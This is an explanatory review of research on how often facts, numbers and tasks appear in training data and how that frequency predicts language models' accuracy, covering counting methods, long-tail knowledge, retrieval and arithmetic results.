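# Training-data frequency as a predictor of when language models acquire facts and skills

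## What does it mean to predict learning from training-data frequency?

A language model learns to continue text by training on an enormous amount of it. How often a name, fact or number appears in that text partly predicts whether the trained model will get it right. Researchers have reported this pattern for factual questions, arithmetic and, in models trained on captioned pictures, image recognition. Several theories also link an item's frequency to how large a model must be to learn it. If these theories hold, someone with access to the training text could count how often a fact or skill appears in it and forecast when models will acquire that fact or skill.

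Predicting learning from training-data frequency starts with counting how often a fact or skill appears in the training data. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of the fact that the poet Dante was born in Florence. Nobody can directly look up how many times that fact appears in hundreds of billions of words of web pages, books and encyclopedia articles, and each way of approximating the number misses something.

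Pretraining is the long first stage of a model's training, and the text it uses is the pretraining corpus. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The Pile, a widely used public corpus, holds roughly 300 billion tokens, and one version of Dolma, the corpus behind the Allen Institute for AI's open OLMo models, holds about 2 trillion. At each step, the model predicts the next token throughout a batch of passages, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the correct token more likely. A model's size is its number of parameters. Developers also save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, which let researchers test the model as it was partway through. An exposure is one occasion in training when the model is trained on a given item. Exposures can outnumber appearances in the corpus because some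 developers run through the same text several times. For example, ten mentions of Dante's birthplace become sixty exposures after six passes.

### Counting a fact in text

The crudest method counts the documents that contain just one of a fact's two names, such as "Dante" or "Florence". Kandpal and colleagues found that both counts rose with a model's accuracy across all their questions, but the relationship vanished among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents. Common names share documents with many other names, so a single-name count seems to predict accuracy mostly because it correlates with how often the pair appears together.

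Most researchers therefore use a co-occurrence count, the number of documents or passages in which the fact's subject and its answer both appear. This still overcounts the documents that state the fact. Kandpal and colleagues took 300 quiz questions and read one matching document for each. A third of the documents held enough to answer the question, another 27% held something relevant, and the remaining 40% did not help. At that rate, 3,000 documents naming both Dante and Florence would include about 1,000 that give his birthplace. Florence also exiled Dante, so the count would include documents that mention only his exile. Overcounting can distort a ranking of facts by frequency, because there is no reason to expect it to affect every fact equally.

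A narrower window helps with some of this. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts a fact only when both names appear in the same sentence, so it misses every case where one sentence introduces Dante and the next reads "he was born in Florence". Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, instead counted pairs within the sequences the model processed, since training software often splits a long document into several sequences. Counts over whole documents were slightly higher. Their method also gives a running total at any checkpoint, and takes about a day on 900 processors for some 10,000 terms.

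Counting mentions is also hard because names vary and can be ambiguous. A text may call Dante "Alighieri" or "the poet", and "Buffalo" can mean a city, an animal or a football team. Researchers usually handle this with entity linking, in which a program decides which encyclopedia entry each name refers to, and they count entries instead of strings. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) labelled the mentions in English Wikipedia by identity, including pronouns and phrases such as "the team", and compared searches of that index with ordinary string searches for 1,000 entities. A language model judged whether each retrieved passage was about the right entity. Far down the results, over 97% of passages from the labelled index were right, against 84% for an exact search on the main name and 27% for a search that ignored capitals and accepted nicknames. Adding nicknames made string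 search worse because they can also be ambiguous. For example, one listed alias of Buffalo, New York is "City of Light", which most writers would use for Paris.

Entity linkers also make errors, and their counts are least reliable for the rarest items, which matter most to a frequency theory. When a linker finds no mention of a fact, the fact may be absent from the corpus or the linker may have missed it. Kandpal and colleagues dropped such questions, as did Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. The latter group also required a match for the exact name in the question, and were left with 2,112 of 14,672 facts on the Pile.

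Even with a perfect linker, researchers must choose which count to use. In a preliminary test, Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, the same questions under two names for the same subject, as one might ask about Pelé and then about Edson Arantes do Nascimento. In 23.7% of pairs, the model was right under one name and wrong under the other. Accuracy correlated with both the frequency of the particular name and the total frequency of all the subject's names, so neither is the single correct count. A similar problem arises across languages. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, point out that "France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in French and English, so one count covers both languages.

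### Captions, pictures and page views

For image models trained on captioned pictures, a frequency count should cover what the images show as well as what the captions name. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted 4,029 visual concepts in three ways: by searching the captions, by running an automatic tagger over the images, and by keeping only the pairs in which caption and image agreed. The third count matters because the caption and image had no concept in common in 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the dataset. Caption searches also pick up other uses of a word. In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar and colleagues (2024) note that a search for "tiger" returns captions about tiger sharks and Tiger Woods, which they filtered out with a language model. The matched count can be no more accurate than the tagger.

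Many developers keep their training corpora private, so outsiders often cannot count frequencies in them. Researchers can instead count in a public corpus and assume that the private one is similar, as Kandpal and colleagues did for OpenAI's GPT-3. This assumption has some support, because their questions ranked in nearly the same order of frequency across five public corpora.

The number of visits to an entity's Wikipedia page can serve as a proxy for a corpus count. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) used page views because corpus counts took massive computation or were noisy, and because page views require only the subject of a question, not its answer. The weakness of using only the subject is that every fact about it gets the same score. Dante's birthplace, which is widely mentioned, scores the same as the most obscure detail of his life.

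Page views also track real counts poorly, especially for rare entities. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) compared page views with mentions in 7.4 trillion tokens of OLMo training text. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and near 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.76. But the sample held only the 200 rarest and 200 most common entities of each type, so this figure largely reflects the difference between the two groups. The correlation was 0.41 among the most common entities and 0.10 among the rarest. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.35, using 35,868 entities and a sample of Wikipedia text. Studies that use page views can therefore show that models do better on famous subjects, but they can't reliably estimate how often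 an obscure subject appears in training data.

### Zipf's law and the long tail

Frequencies in text are extremely unequal. Under Zipf's law, an item's frequency falls as a power of its rank *r*, *f*(*r*) = *C*/*r*^*s*, where *C* is the frequency of the most common item and the exponent *s* is often close to 1. Suppose *s* is exactly 1 and there are 100,000 items, the most common of which appears a million times. The tenth then appears 100,000 times, the thousandth 1,000 times and the last only 10 times. The top ten items account for about 24% of all mentions. The rarest 90,000 or so, known as the long tail, appear fewer than 100 times each and together account for about 19%.

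Real corpora look broadly like this. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) found 441 million mentions of China in the OLMo-2 corpus and 6.8 million of Luxembourg. Udandarao and colleagues counted visual concepts and found that more than two-thirds had almost negligible frequencies relative to the size of the dataset.

*TailNLG* (2026) notes that there is no agreed point at which the tail begins. Kandpal and colleagues call a question rare when it has fewer than 100 relevant documents, and Gottesman and colleagues use a cut-off of 100 shared passages. The corpus of Gottesman and colleagues has only 3.6 billion tokens, so a hundred mentions make up a share of it about 80 times larger than they would in the Pile. Whether a raw count or a share of the corpus predicts learning better is a separate question, and results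 measured in one unit do not automatically apply to the other.

### Straight lines and averages

Frequencies span many powers of ten, so researchers plot them on a logarithmic scale. The results often look log-linear, meaning the score rises by a fixed amount each time frequency is ten times higher. Going from 10 mentions to 100 then brings the same gain as going from 100,000 to a million.

The plots usually show averages. Kandpal and colleagues group questions by their number of relevant documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) and plot each group's accuracy. Udandarao and colleagues also average within bins. Averaging makes a trend easier to see but hides the scatter within each bin, as the following invented figures illustrate.

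| Mentions in corpus (invented) | Facts tested | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 100 | 30 |
| 10–99 | 100 | 40 |
| 100–999 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000–9,999 | 100 | 60 |
| 10,000–99,999 | 100 | 70 |

The averages for the five bins lie exactly on a straight line, with a correlation of 1. Across the 500 individual facts, each scored right or wrong, the correlation between bin and correctness is only 0.28. The best possible frequency cut-off classifies 310 of the 500 facts correctly, compared with 250 for guessing.

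Real data show much the same pattern. Nishida and colleagues plot a clear rise in accuracy over 20 frequency bins, but for single items the correlation between an entity's log frequency and accuracy is only about 0.14 to 0.24, depending on the model and the kind of name. Mallen and colleagues used page views instead and found correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.4. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.93 between log frequency and the probability of recall, pooled over twelve languages. They also looked for the frequency cut-off that best separates known facts from unknown ones in each language. For English, after they removed facts with identical spellings in other languages, the best cut-off classified 751 of 914 facts correctly. Of those 914 facts, 747 were known, so labelling every fact "known" would have been almost as accurate.

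The trend can be real even if frequency correlates only weakly with individual answers. Each answer is either right or wrong, so the answers can't fall along a line, and errors in the counts weaken the correlation further. But we can use a binned trend to predict results for a group, such as the share of rare birthplaces that a model will get right, far more reliably than the result for one person, such as Dante.

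### Facts, concepts and skills

In this literature, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and answer, such as (Dante, place of birth, Florence). The subject and answer are names that can be searched for. A visual concept is a kind of thing or activity that a model should recognise in a picture, such as a goldfish or someone brushing their teeth, and it has both a name and an appearance. A skill is the ability to carry out a procedure on inputs that may be new, such as adding two numbers or saying which of two countries is larger. Texts that involve a skill don't reliably name it. For example, shop receipts, league tables and physics homework all involve addition, mostly without the word "addition".

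Merullo and colleagues left non-factual relations out of their study because these relations have no obvious pair of words to count. A model may associate pilots with men, but "pilot" does not lead to "man" in text the way "France" leads to "Paris".

Chan and colleagues avoided the problem by writing the practice material themselves. They trained small models on natural text mixed with sentences that compare the areas of two countries using a fixed template, so they knew exactly how much practice the models got. The models learned to compare areas when these sentences made up 0.1% of the text, but never did at 0.01%. Practice is harder to count in ordinary text, where a model could learn the same comparison from an atlas table or a passing remark about a long border, and nobody knows how many template sentences each of those is worth.

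The skill is also hard to test for. Countries that appear often in text tend to be large, so a model that always names the one that appears more often will answer many size comparisons correctly without comparing sizes.

### Four claims about frequency

The statement that frequency predicts learning can mean any of four things:

1. In one finished model, frequent items score higher than rare ones.
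2. Within one training run, the model learns frequent items earlier.
3. Rarer items need a larger model.
4. Rarer items need more training data.

Only the claims about training time, model size and data are about when a model acquires something. Testing one finished model can show whether it knows more about Dante than about a forgotten poet, but not that it once knew nothing about Dante or that a larger model would learn about the forgotten poet. The score may not even reflect knowledge of the facts. Mallen and colleagues found that when a question has few possible answers, models often give the most common one, such as "red" for a question about colour.

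To show that models learn frequent items earlier, researchers need a series of checkpoints and a count of how often each item had appeared in the training data by each checkpoint. They also need a rule for when an item counts as learned, because models lose facts as well as gain them. Gottesman and colleagues tested a model every 20,000 steps and found that it gained and lost frequent facts more often than rare ones.

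Testing a claim about model size requires models of different sizes trained on the same text. Mallen and colleagues concluded that larger models reliably know facts at lower levels of popularity. When frequency is counted in the training corpus, the corresponding measure is the threshold frequency, the lowest frequency at which a model of a given size reliably learns items of a given kind. One theory, the quantization model, predicts how this threshold falls as models grow.

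When a model goes through its corpus once, needing more data to learn a fact is nearly the same as learning it later, because every further step brings new text. The two differ when a developer repeats the corpus, which adds exposures without adding new text. Model size and the amount of training data are also hard to separate, because developers often train larger models for longer. The OLMo 2 models, which range from 1 to 32 billion parameters, drew on the same mixture of text but, as Nishida and colleagues note, had different training budgets. If only the largest model correctly states where a minor poet was born, the reason may be its extra parameters or its extra exposures.

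## Do language models know best the facts their training data repeats?

A fully trained language model usually answers questions about facts that appear often in its training data better than questions about rare ones. Researchers have more evidence for this than for any other link between frequency and learning. Kandpal and colleagues first circulated the founding result in 2022.

They ran the entity linker DBpedia Spotlight over 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. The text came from five corpora: the Pile, the English part of ROOTS (the corpus behind the BLOOM models), C4, OpenWebText and Wikipedia. For each entity, they stored a list of the documents that mention it. They then ran the linker over two standard question sets, TriviaQA (quiz questions) and Natural Questions (questions that people typed into Google).

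A question can name several things and accept several answers, so the researchers needed a rule for choosing one pair of names to count. They took the most common entity among the accepted answers, then the entity in the question that shared the most documents with it. The question about Dante's birthplace accepts Florence, City of Florence or Italy, and the rule picks Dante and Florence. The number of documents that mention both names is the question's number of relevant documents. Only about 60% of the documents the researchers checked by hand had any bearing on the question. But if the irrelevant documents are spread more or less at random across questions, they make the trend harder to see and don't create it.

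The study tested BLOOM models of 560 million to 176 billion parameters and GPT-Neo models of 125 million to 20 billion, and counted relevant documents in the corpus each family was trained on. Each prompt gave four solved examples before the question, and an answer had to match an accepted one exactly. On TriviaQA, the largest BLOOM model answered about 25% of questions with around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000, a gain of roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in frequency.

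Repetition improved accuracy much less in small models. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest, so the smallest must have missed more than three-quarters of those questions. The trend was the same on Natural Questions, but accuracy was lower.

### Obscure subjects

At about the same time, *When Not to Trust Language Models* reported a similar pattern using Wikipedia page views. Existing question sets leaned heavily towards famous subjects, so Mallen and colleagues built PopQA. They drew facts of 16 types from Wikidata, a public database, and turned them into about 14,000 questions such as "Who was the director of …?" GPT-3 answered 35% of PopQA correctly, and the largest GPT-Neo model 25%. On the 4,000 questions whose subjects had the fewest page views, these figures fell to 19% and 16%.

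Some of those correct answers were probably guesses. On questions about which country something is in, accuracy was high regardless of popularity, apparently because models could often guess the country from the name. Accuracy rose steadily with popularity on questions about a film's director, which the title rarely reveals. Frequency therefore predicts accuracy best when a model can answer only from memory.

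Mallen and colleagues also found that increasing model size improved accuracy mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a 6-billion-parameter model scored 15%, one percentage point below a model more than three times its size. Kandpal and colleagues, by contrast, found that accuracy on rare questions rose steadily with model size, and extrapolated the trend to models far larger than any that existed. The two groups may have meant different things by "rare". PopQA covers much more obscure subjects than Natural Questions, and Mallen and colleagues suggested that earlier work had found larger benefits from size because it tested more popular subjects.

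Gottesman and colleagues later used PopQA to compare five possible predictors of accuracy in models they had trained on their labelled version of Wikipedia. The predictors were the number of passages containing both the subject and the answer, the number containing the subject, the number containing the answer, the subject's page views, and the answer's page views. The number of passages containing both tracked accuracy best, including for models that other groups had trained on much broader text. This supports Kandpal and colleagues' choice of measure.

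Their own billion-parameter model did much better on common facts than on rare ones. It answered 66% of the PopQA questions whose subject and answer often appear together, but only 7.4% of PopQA as a whole. OLMo-2-1B, which is the same size but trained on about a thousand times as much text, scored 74% and 13.9%. It still missed most of PopQA, which consists mostly of rare facts.

*NanoKnow* (2026) repeated the test with a stricter count, using nanochat, a small open language model, and its training corpus, FineWeb-Edu. A document counted only if it contained the answer and a second language model confirmed that it supported the answer. This should remove many of the useless matches that Kandpal and colleagues had to accept. Accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with more than 50 such documents as on questions with 1 to 5.

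### Are rare questions simply harder?

Accuracy might rise with frequency for a reason unrelated to training. Questions about obscure things could be harder because they are more intricate or ambiguous, and a model might fail on them however often the facts appeared in its training data.

Kandpal and colleagues checked this against human performance. For a group of questions in the Natural Questions dataset, five people had each given an answer with the relevant background text in front of them. The researchers scored one person's answer against the other four and found that people were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. They suggested this was because questions about rare things tend to be simple and the Wikipedia pages about those things tend to be short. GPT-Neo models showed roughly the same trend when they also received the passage containing the answer.

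So the rare questions are not more confusing. But this was a test of reading, and models without the passage have to rely on memory, so the comparison can't show that an obscure birthplace is as easy to memorise as a famous one. People answering from memory would presumably also do better on questions about Dante than on questions about a forgotten poet.

A stronger test is to remove the facts from the training data and train again. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4. They then sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to them, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, while both did about equally badly on questions that originally had few.

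This rules out one version of the objection, that common questions are easy enough to answer from general knowledge or by guessing. If they were, the second model should still have answered them. Its failure indicates that the first model had learned the answers from the deleted documents.

The experiment has a serious weakness, though. Documents about common facts are numerous and cover many other topics, so the deletions removed about 30% of C4. The second model therefore trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues tried to account for this by examining only the questions whose documents they had deleted, but a general decline would lower accuracy on those questions too. A better test would compare the drop on those questions with the drop on equally common questions whose documents were kept. Since the second model was only slightly worse overall,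 the shorter training probably explains only part of the drop.

The experiment also compares many documents with none. It is good evidence that a fact must appear in the training data for a model to learn it, but weaker evidence on whether raising the number of documents from 100 to 1,000 would by itself raise accuracy. Researchers need to control the number of exposures directly to test that.

### The same facts are rare almost everywhere

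Even if rarity in the corpus causes the failures, adding text from other sources may not fix them, because a fact that is rare in one large collection of web text is usually rare in others. The TriviaQA questions ranked in nearly the same order in all five of Kandpal and colleagues' corpora, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.97. The lowest correlations all involved Wikipedia, and none among the other four corpora fell below 0.94.

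More text of the same kind would help only a little. BLOOM's curve rises ten points with each tenfold increase in relevant documents, so five times as many would add about seven points if a larger corpus simply moved every question along that curve. Kandpal and colleagues likewise expected that collecting moderately more data, or more diverse data, would do little for rare facts.

These correlations cover questions of all frequencies, but agreement may be weaker among the rarest facts alone, as it is between page views and corpus counts.

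### How much frequency explains about a single question

Nishida and colleagues found low correlations between frequency and accuracy on individual questions. The square of a correlation gives the share of variance that one quantity accounts for in the other, so frequency accounts for roughly 2% to 6% of the variation in accuracy in their data. Even the strongest correlation in PopQA, about 0.4 for GPT-3, corresponds to only about 16%.

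The strength of the link also changes with model size, but the direction differs between model families. It grew from 0.18 at 410 million parameters to 0.22 at 12 billion in the Pythia models, but shrank from 0.21 at 1 billion to 0.15 at 32 billion in the OLMo 2 models. The link may be weaker in less capable models because they often lack even common facts, and in highly capable models because they have learned most common facts and many rare ones, and their remaining errors have other causes. The larger OLMo 2 models also trained on more text, which may have weakened the link too.

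Part of the remaining variation comes from which name a question uses for its subject. Across 13 models, Nishida and colleagues found that changing a name's spelling had little effect, but using a nickname or abbreviation often turned a right answer into a wrong one. Sometimes a model failed on the standard name but succeeded on an alternative.

The frequency of the particular name explains only some of this. For questions that used an entity's standard name, the frequency of that name added almost no information beyond how often the entity appeared under all its names. Text about "the Big Apple" apparently helps a model answer questions about New York.

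Training passages also differ in how clearly they name things. Gottesman and colleagues looked at facts whose subject and answer were both mentioned in more than 1,000 passages, and compared the ones their model got right with the ones it got wrong. For the facts it got right, a larger share of the passages spelled out both names rather than using "he" or "the team". Counting all these passages equally will overestimate how much a model can learn from some of them. But the comparison shows only a correlation, and nobody has yet rewritten the vague passages to see whether the model then learns more.

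### One fact, asked in two directions

Models can do much better on a question about two people when it names them in one order rather than the other, even though the same number of documents mention both people. For instance, OLMo 2 13B accepted that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but not that Raul has a sibling named Diego.

He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, tested this systematically with four relations that hold in both directions: marriage, being siblings, sharing a border, and being twin towns. They built a searchable index of the 11-terabyte Dolma corpus and counted the matches for all of each entity's names. They turned each fact into a yes-or-no question in both directions. To allow for unfamiliar names, they tried up to 36 combinations of synonyms for each question and counted the fact as recognised if the model answered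 "yes" to any of them.

The table shows the percentage of true marriages that OLMo 2 32B recognised when one partner had at least 100,000 mentions.

| Mentions of the less common partner | Common partner named first | Rare partner named first |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 76.8% | 58.9% |
| 10,000–100,000 | 75.2% | 66.2% |

When both partners had more than 100,000 mentions, the order of their names made no significant difference. The gap for siblings also shrank, from 11 points to 5 and then to less than 1, as mentions of the rarer sibling increased. Shared borders showed little or no gap. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B also did better with the common name first, even though the counts came from a corpus they may not have trained on.

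He and colleagues suggest that writers usually make the better-known person the subject of a sentence and put that name first. A model that learns by predicting the next word would then predict Raul after Diego more often in training than Diego after Raul. If that is right, the best count for predicting an answer would include only passages where the two names appear in the same order as in the question.

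The gap could also arise if the model were more likely to answer "yes" when a question opens with a famous name, even if it had learned no more about that marriage. Every question concerned a true fact, so "yes" was always correct. Adding questions about false marriages, between people as famous or obscure as those in the true ones, would distinguish the two explanations.

### Does the gap persist in newer models?

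Many of the models in these studies trained on a few hundred billion tokens, but recent models train on far more. Qwen3, for example, trained on 36 trillion, according to its developers. With so much text, even a rare fact may appear often enough for a model to learn it.

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) looked for a frequency effect in 31 models, including Qwen3 and Ministral 3. Their prompts stated a false capital, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital of Poland. They measured how often a model ignored the false statement and gave the capital it had memorised. In 17 of the 31 models, this happened more often for countries with common names. Frequency made no difference in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, two of the largest models tested.

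They offer two explanations. These models may have been trained on so much text that they learned even the capitals of rarely mentioned countries well. Or the frequencies may be wrong for Qwen3, since they came from a general word-frequency list rather than its private training corpus.

Another of their findings suggests a simpler reason. With the same style of question, Qwen3-14B gave the memorised capital 0% of the time and Qwen3-32B about 2%. A model that almost always repeats the false capital gives hardly any memorised answers, so there is little for frequency to predict. When the question ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" instead, both models gave the memorised capital about 95% of the time. They had the knowledge, but whether they used it depended largely on the wording. The absence of a frequency effect in these two models is therefore weak evidence that the gap between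 common and rare facts has closed.

Capitals are also a poor test of rare knowledge, because models with at least 1.4 billion parameters named 85% or more of them when the prompt contained no false statement.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, give more direct evidence. They tested 13 models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, and tried to separate facts a model has never stored from those it has stored but cannot recall. To test storage, they showed the model the Wikipedia text leading up to the answer, then had it complete the sentence in one test and answer a question about the fact in the other. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either test. To test recall, they asked four questions without that text, two in each direction, and counted the fact as recalled only if the model passed all four. To pass a test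 or question, the model had to answer correctly in more than half of the gradable attempts.

Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. It could directly recall 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored, but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Overall, it could directly recall about 84% of all the popular facts and 60% of all the rare ones. The gap between popular and rare facts therefore persisted in a leading model, but most of it came from failures of recall, not storage.

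Smaller models, by contrast, had failed to store many of the facts. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 was missing 85% of them, and the 27-billion-parameter version 23%. In small models, whether a fact was stored also depended much more on its popularity than it did in the leading models.

Letting a model reason before answering narrowed the gap in recall between rare and popular facts. Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts rose by 20 points to about 83% for rare facts, and by 11 points to about 96% for popular ones. None of the questions required several steps of reasoning, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that the extra text a model writes mainly helps it find facts it has already stored. Across the models built for reasoning, writing this text recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but not directly recalled, and at most 20% of those it had not stored.

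The method probably overstates storage relative to recall in two ways. A fact needed only one success to count as stored but four to count as recalled. The storage test also supplied about a hundred words of context, from which a strong model could sometimes work out an answer it had never memorised, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess. The difference in recall between popular and rare facts does not depend on comparing storage with recall, since both groups faced the same questions. But every fact came from Wikipedia, and many facts in training data are more obscure than anything in an encyclopedia.

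In the same tests, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when questions followed the order of the Wikipedia text and 74% when they reversed it. With multiple-choice answers, none of the 13 models did noticeably worse on reversed questions. The models had evidently stored a link that they could recognise in both directions but recall more easily in one. This fits poorly with He and colleagues' finding that models also fail to recognise reversed facts, though that study used different models and concentrated on pairs in which one member was very rare.

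Rare facts with more than one published version remain difficult even for the largest models. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions about obscure facts that sources report differently, and measured how often a model gave every version. Open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did so 5.5% of the time on average, while the best open model with more than a trillion parameters did so 52.4% of the time. Extra reasoning helped some leading models considerably, but it could make smaller models omit the less prominent version. The questions cover only rare facts, so these scores can't show how much better the models would do on common ones.

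### Supplying the text

Developers can also avoid relying on a model's memory by using retrieval, in which a search program finds text related to the question and gives it to the model to read. When Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models the 300 words of Wikipedia surrounding the correct answer, accuracy rose sharply, most of all on questions about rare facts. The models then did slightly worse on common facts than on rare ones, reversing the usual trend.

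In practice, the search program has to find the passage first. Kandpal and colleagues used BM25, a standard word-matching method, to add three Wikipedia paragraphs to each prompt. The models improved at every level of frequency, and again most on questions about rare facts. But how well BM25 found the right passage still depended mildly on frequency, so retrieval moved part of the problem from the model to the search program.

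*When Not to Trust Language Models* shows that retrieval can also make answers worse. When given a single retrieved paragraph, GPT-3 went from wrong to right on 17% of PopQA questions and from right to wrong on 10%. The paragraph contained the answer in 88% of the cases that improved but only 14% of those that got worse, so most of the new errors came from unhelpful paragraphs overriding correct recall. These errors were concentrated among popular subjects, which the model already knew.

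Mallen and colleagues used frequency to decide when a model should search for text. Their system looked up a subject's page views and searched only if the number fell below a threshold, set separately for each type of question. The best version answered 46.5% of PopQA correctly, 5.3 percentage points more than the best method that treated all questions alike, and the approach could halve the cost of using GPT-3. Smaller models gained much less, because they answered so few questions correctly without searching that it was almost always better to search.

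Giving a model a relevant passage to read does not always remove the effect of frequency. In *NanoKnow*, nanochat's accuracy with such a passage still generally rose with the number of training documents that supported the answer. Kandpal and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-Neo. Nanochat may be better at finding an answer in a passage when that answer appeared in its training data, but the different models, passages and ways of counting could also explain the disagreement.

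## Does the frequency of numbers and words affect arithmetic and reasoning?

In early tests, how well language models multiplied depended heavily on how often the numbers appeared in their training data. A model has to learn Dante's birthplace from text, but it could work out 23 × 18 without having seen that problem, so frequency should matter little if models learn multiplication as a procedure.

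In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and two smaller GPT-Neo models. All three were trained on the Pile, so the researchers could count how often each whole number below a million appears there, and how often two numbers appear within five words of each other. They asked 5,000 multiplication questions, such as "What is 23 times 18?", and 5,000 addition questions, with a first number below 100 and a second from 1 to 50. They also asked the models to convert lengths of time, such as hours into minutes. Most prompts included a few solved examples.

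The researchers ranked the first number in each question by frequency and compared accuracy on the most common tenth with accuracy on the rarest tenth. With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right overall, and the gap between the two groups was 77.6 percentage points. It must have answered at least 77.6% correctly for the most common numbers and at most 22.4% for the rarest. The gap widened to 89.9 points when they ranked questions by how often the first number appeared near the correct answer. Even the rarest of these numbers appear in the Pile on the order of a million times, far more often than any fact in the long tail.

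The table shows GPT-J's results with 16 solved examples. For time conversions, the researchers counted how often the number appeared near the unit, such as "24" near "hours".

| Task | Answered correctly | Gap between common and rare (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 40.9% | 73.3 |
| Addition | 88.6% | 16.4 |
| Minutes to seconds | 58.4% | 82.7 |
| Years to months | 56.7% | 58.7 |
| Decades to years | 100% | 0 |

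GPT-J was more than 20 percentage points more accurate on 24 than on 23, a less common number, when each was multiplied by every number from 1 to 50. This gap is surprising because the two numbers are about equally easy to multiply by hand. A person could work out 23 × 18 as 230 + 184 = 414, and 24 × 18 as 240 + 192 = 432. A model that applied the same rule should do about equally well on both numbers.

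The headline gap of over 70 points is a less fair comparison because common numbers tend to be small or round, such as 2, 10 and 20, and these are also the easiest to multiply. Razeghi and colleagues did not claim that frequency caused the whole gap, and warned that they might not have eliminated other factors. Neighbouring numbers such as 23 and 24 give better evidence because they differ much less in difficulty.

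### Recall or an unreliable procedure?

The models may have recalled or approximated sums they had seen, or they may have learned a procedure but made more mistakes with rarer numbers. Both explanations predict that a weak model will be less accurate with rarer numbers, but their predictions differ as models improve.

A model that only recalls answers to arithmetic problems must learn them more or less one at a time. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, and hardly any of them appear in text as multiplication problems with their answers. Such a model could master two-digit multiplication and still fail on almost all four-digit problems.

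If models follow an unreliable procedure, making fewer mistakes at each step should improve their results on both common and rare numbers. Suppose a calculation takes ten steps, and a model gets each step right 90% of the time with common numbers and 80% with rare ones. It will reach the right answer 35% of the time with common numbers and 11% with rare ones, a gap of 24 points. If its error rate at each step falls tenfold, it will score 90% and 82%. If the error rate falls tenfold again, it will score 99% and 98%, and the gap will almost vanish. But on a calculation with 100 steps, the same model would score 90% and 82%. If this explanation is right, the gap should close on easy problems and reappear on harder ones.

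Razeghi and colleagues' own results don't settle the matter. In one test they replaced the word "times" or "plus" with a "#" sign, so the model had to infer the operation from the solved examples. As the number of examples rose from 2 to 16, GPT-J's accuracy on addition rose from 7.8% to 26.2%, and the gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers grew from 18.1 to 38.5 points. The extra examples helped mainly with common numbers, as one would expect if the model were recalling sums. But the gap vanished when GPT-J converted decades to years, which only requires putting a zero on the end, so the model could evidently apply a very simple rule to common and rare numbers alike.

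### Rare versions of common tasks

A task can be rare even when the words and numbers in it are common. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compared common tasks with rare ones of similar difficulty. GPT-4 was right 33% of the time when asked to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it was never right when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, which has no everyday use. Choosing the inputs so that both tasks had the same answers made little difference.

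They also counted how often the C4 corpus mentions four ways of sorting a list.

| Sorting task | Mentions in C4 | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Words, alphabetical order | 95,942 | 80% |
| Words, reverse alphabetical order | 629 | 32% |
| Numbers, ascending order | 21,562 | 82% |
| Numbers, descending order | 31,378 | 80% |

Reversing the sort order changed GPT-4's performance greatly on words, where one order is about 150 times more common than the other, but hardly at all on numbers, where the two orders are about equally common. This suggests that sorting backwards is not harder in itself. The frequencies come from C4, a proxy for GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI has not released.

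GPT-4's results on ciphers were the clearest sign that it lacked a general procedure. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so a shift of 1 turns "cat" into "dbu". Most shift ciphers in web text use a shift of 1, 3 or 13. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2, even though counting back letters works for all three.

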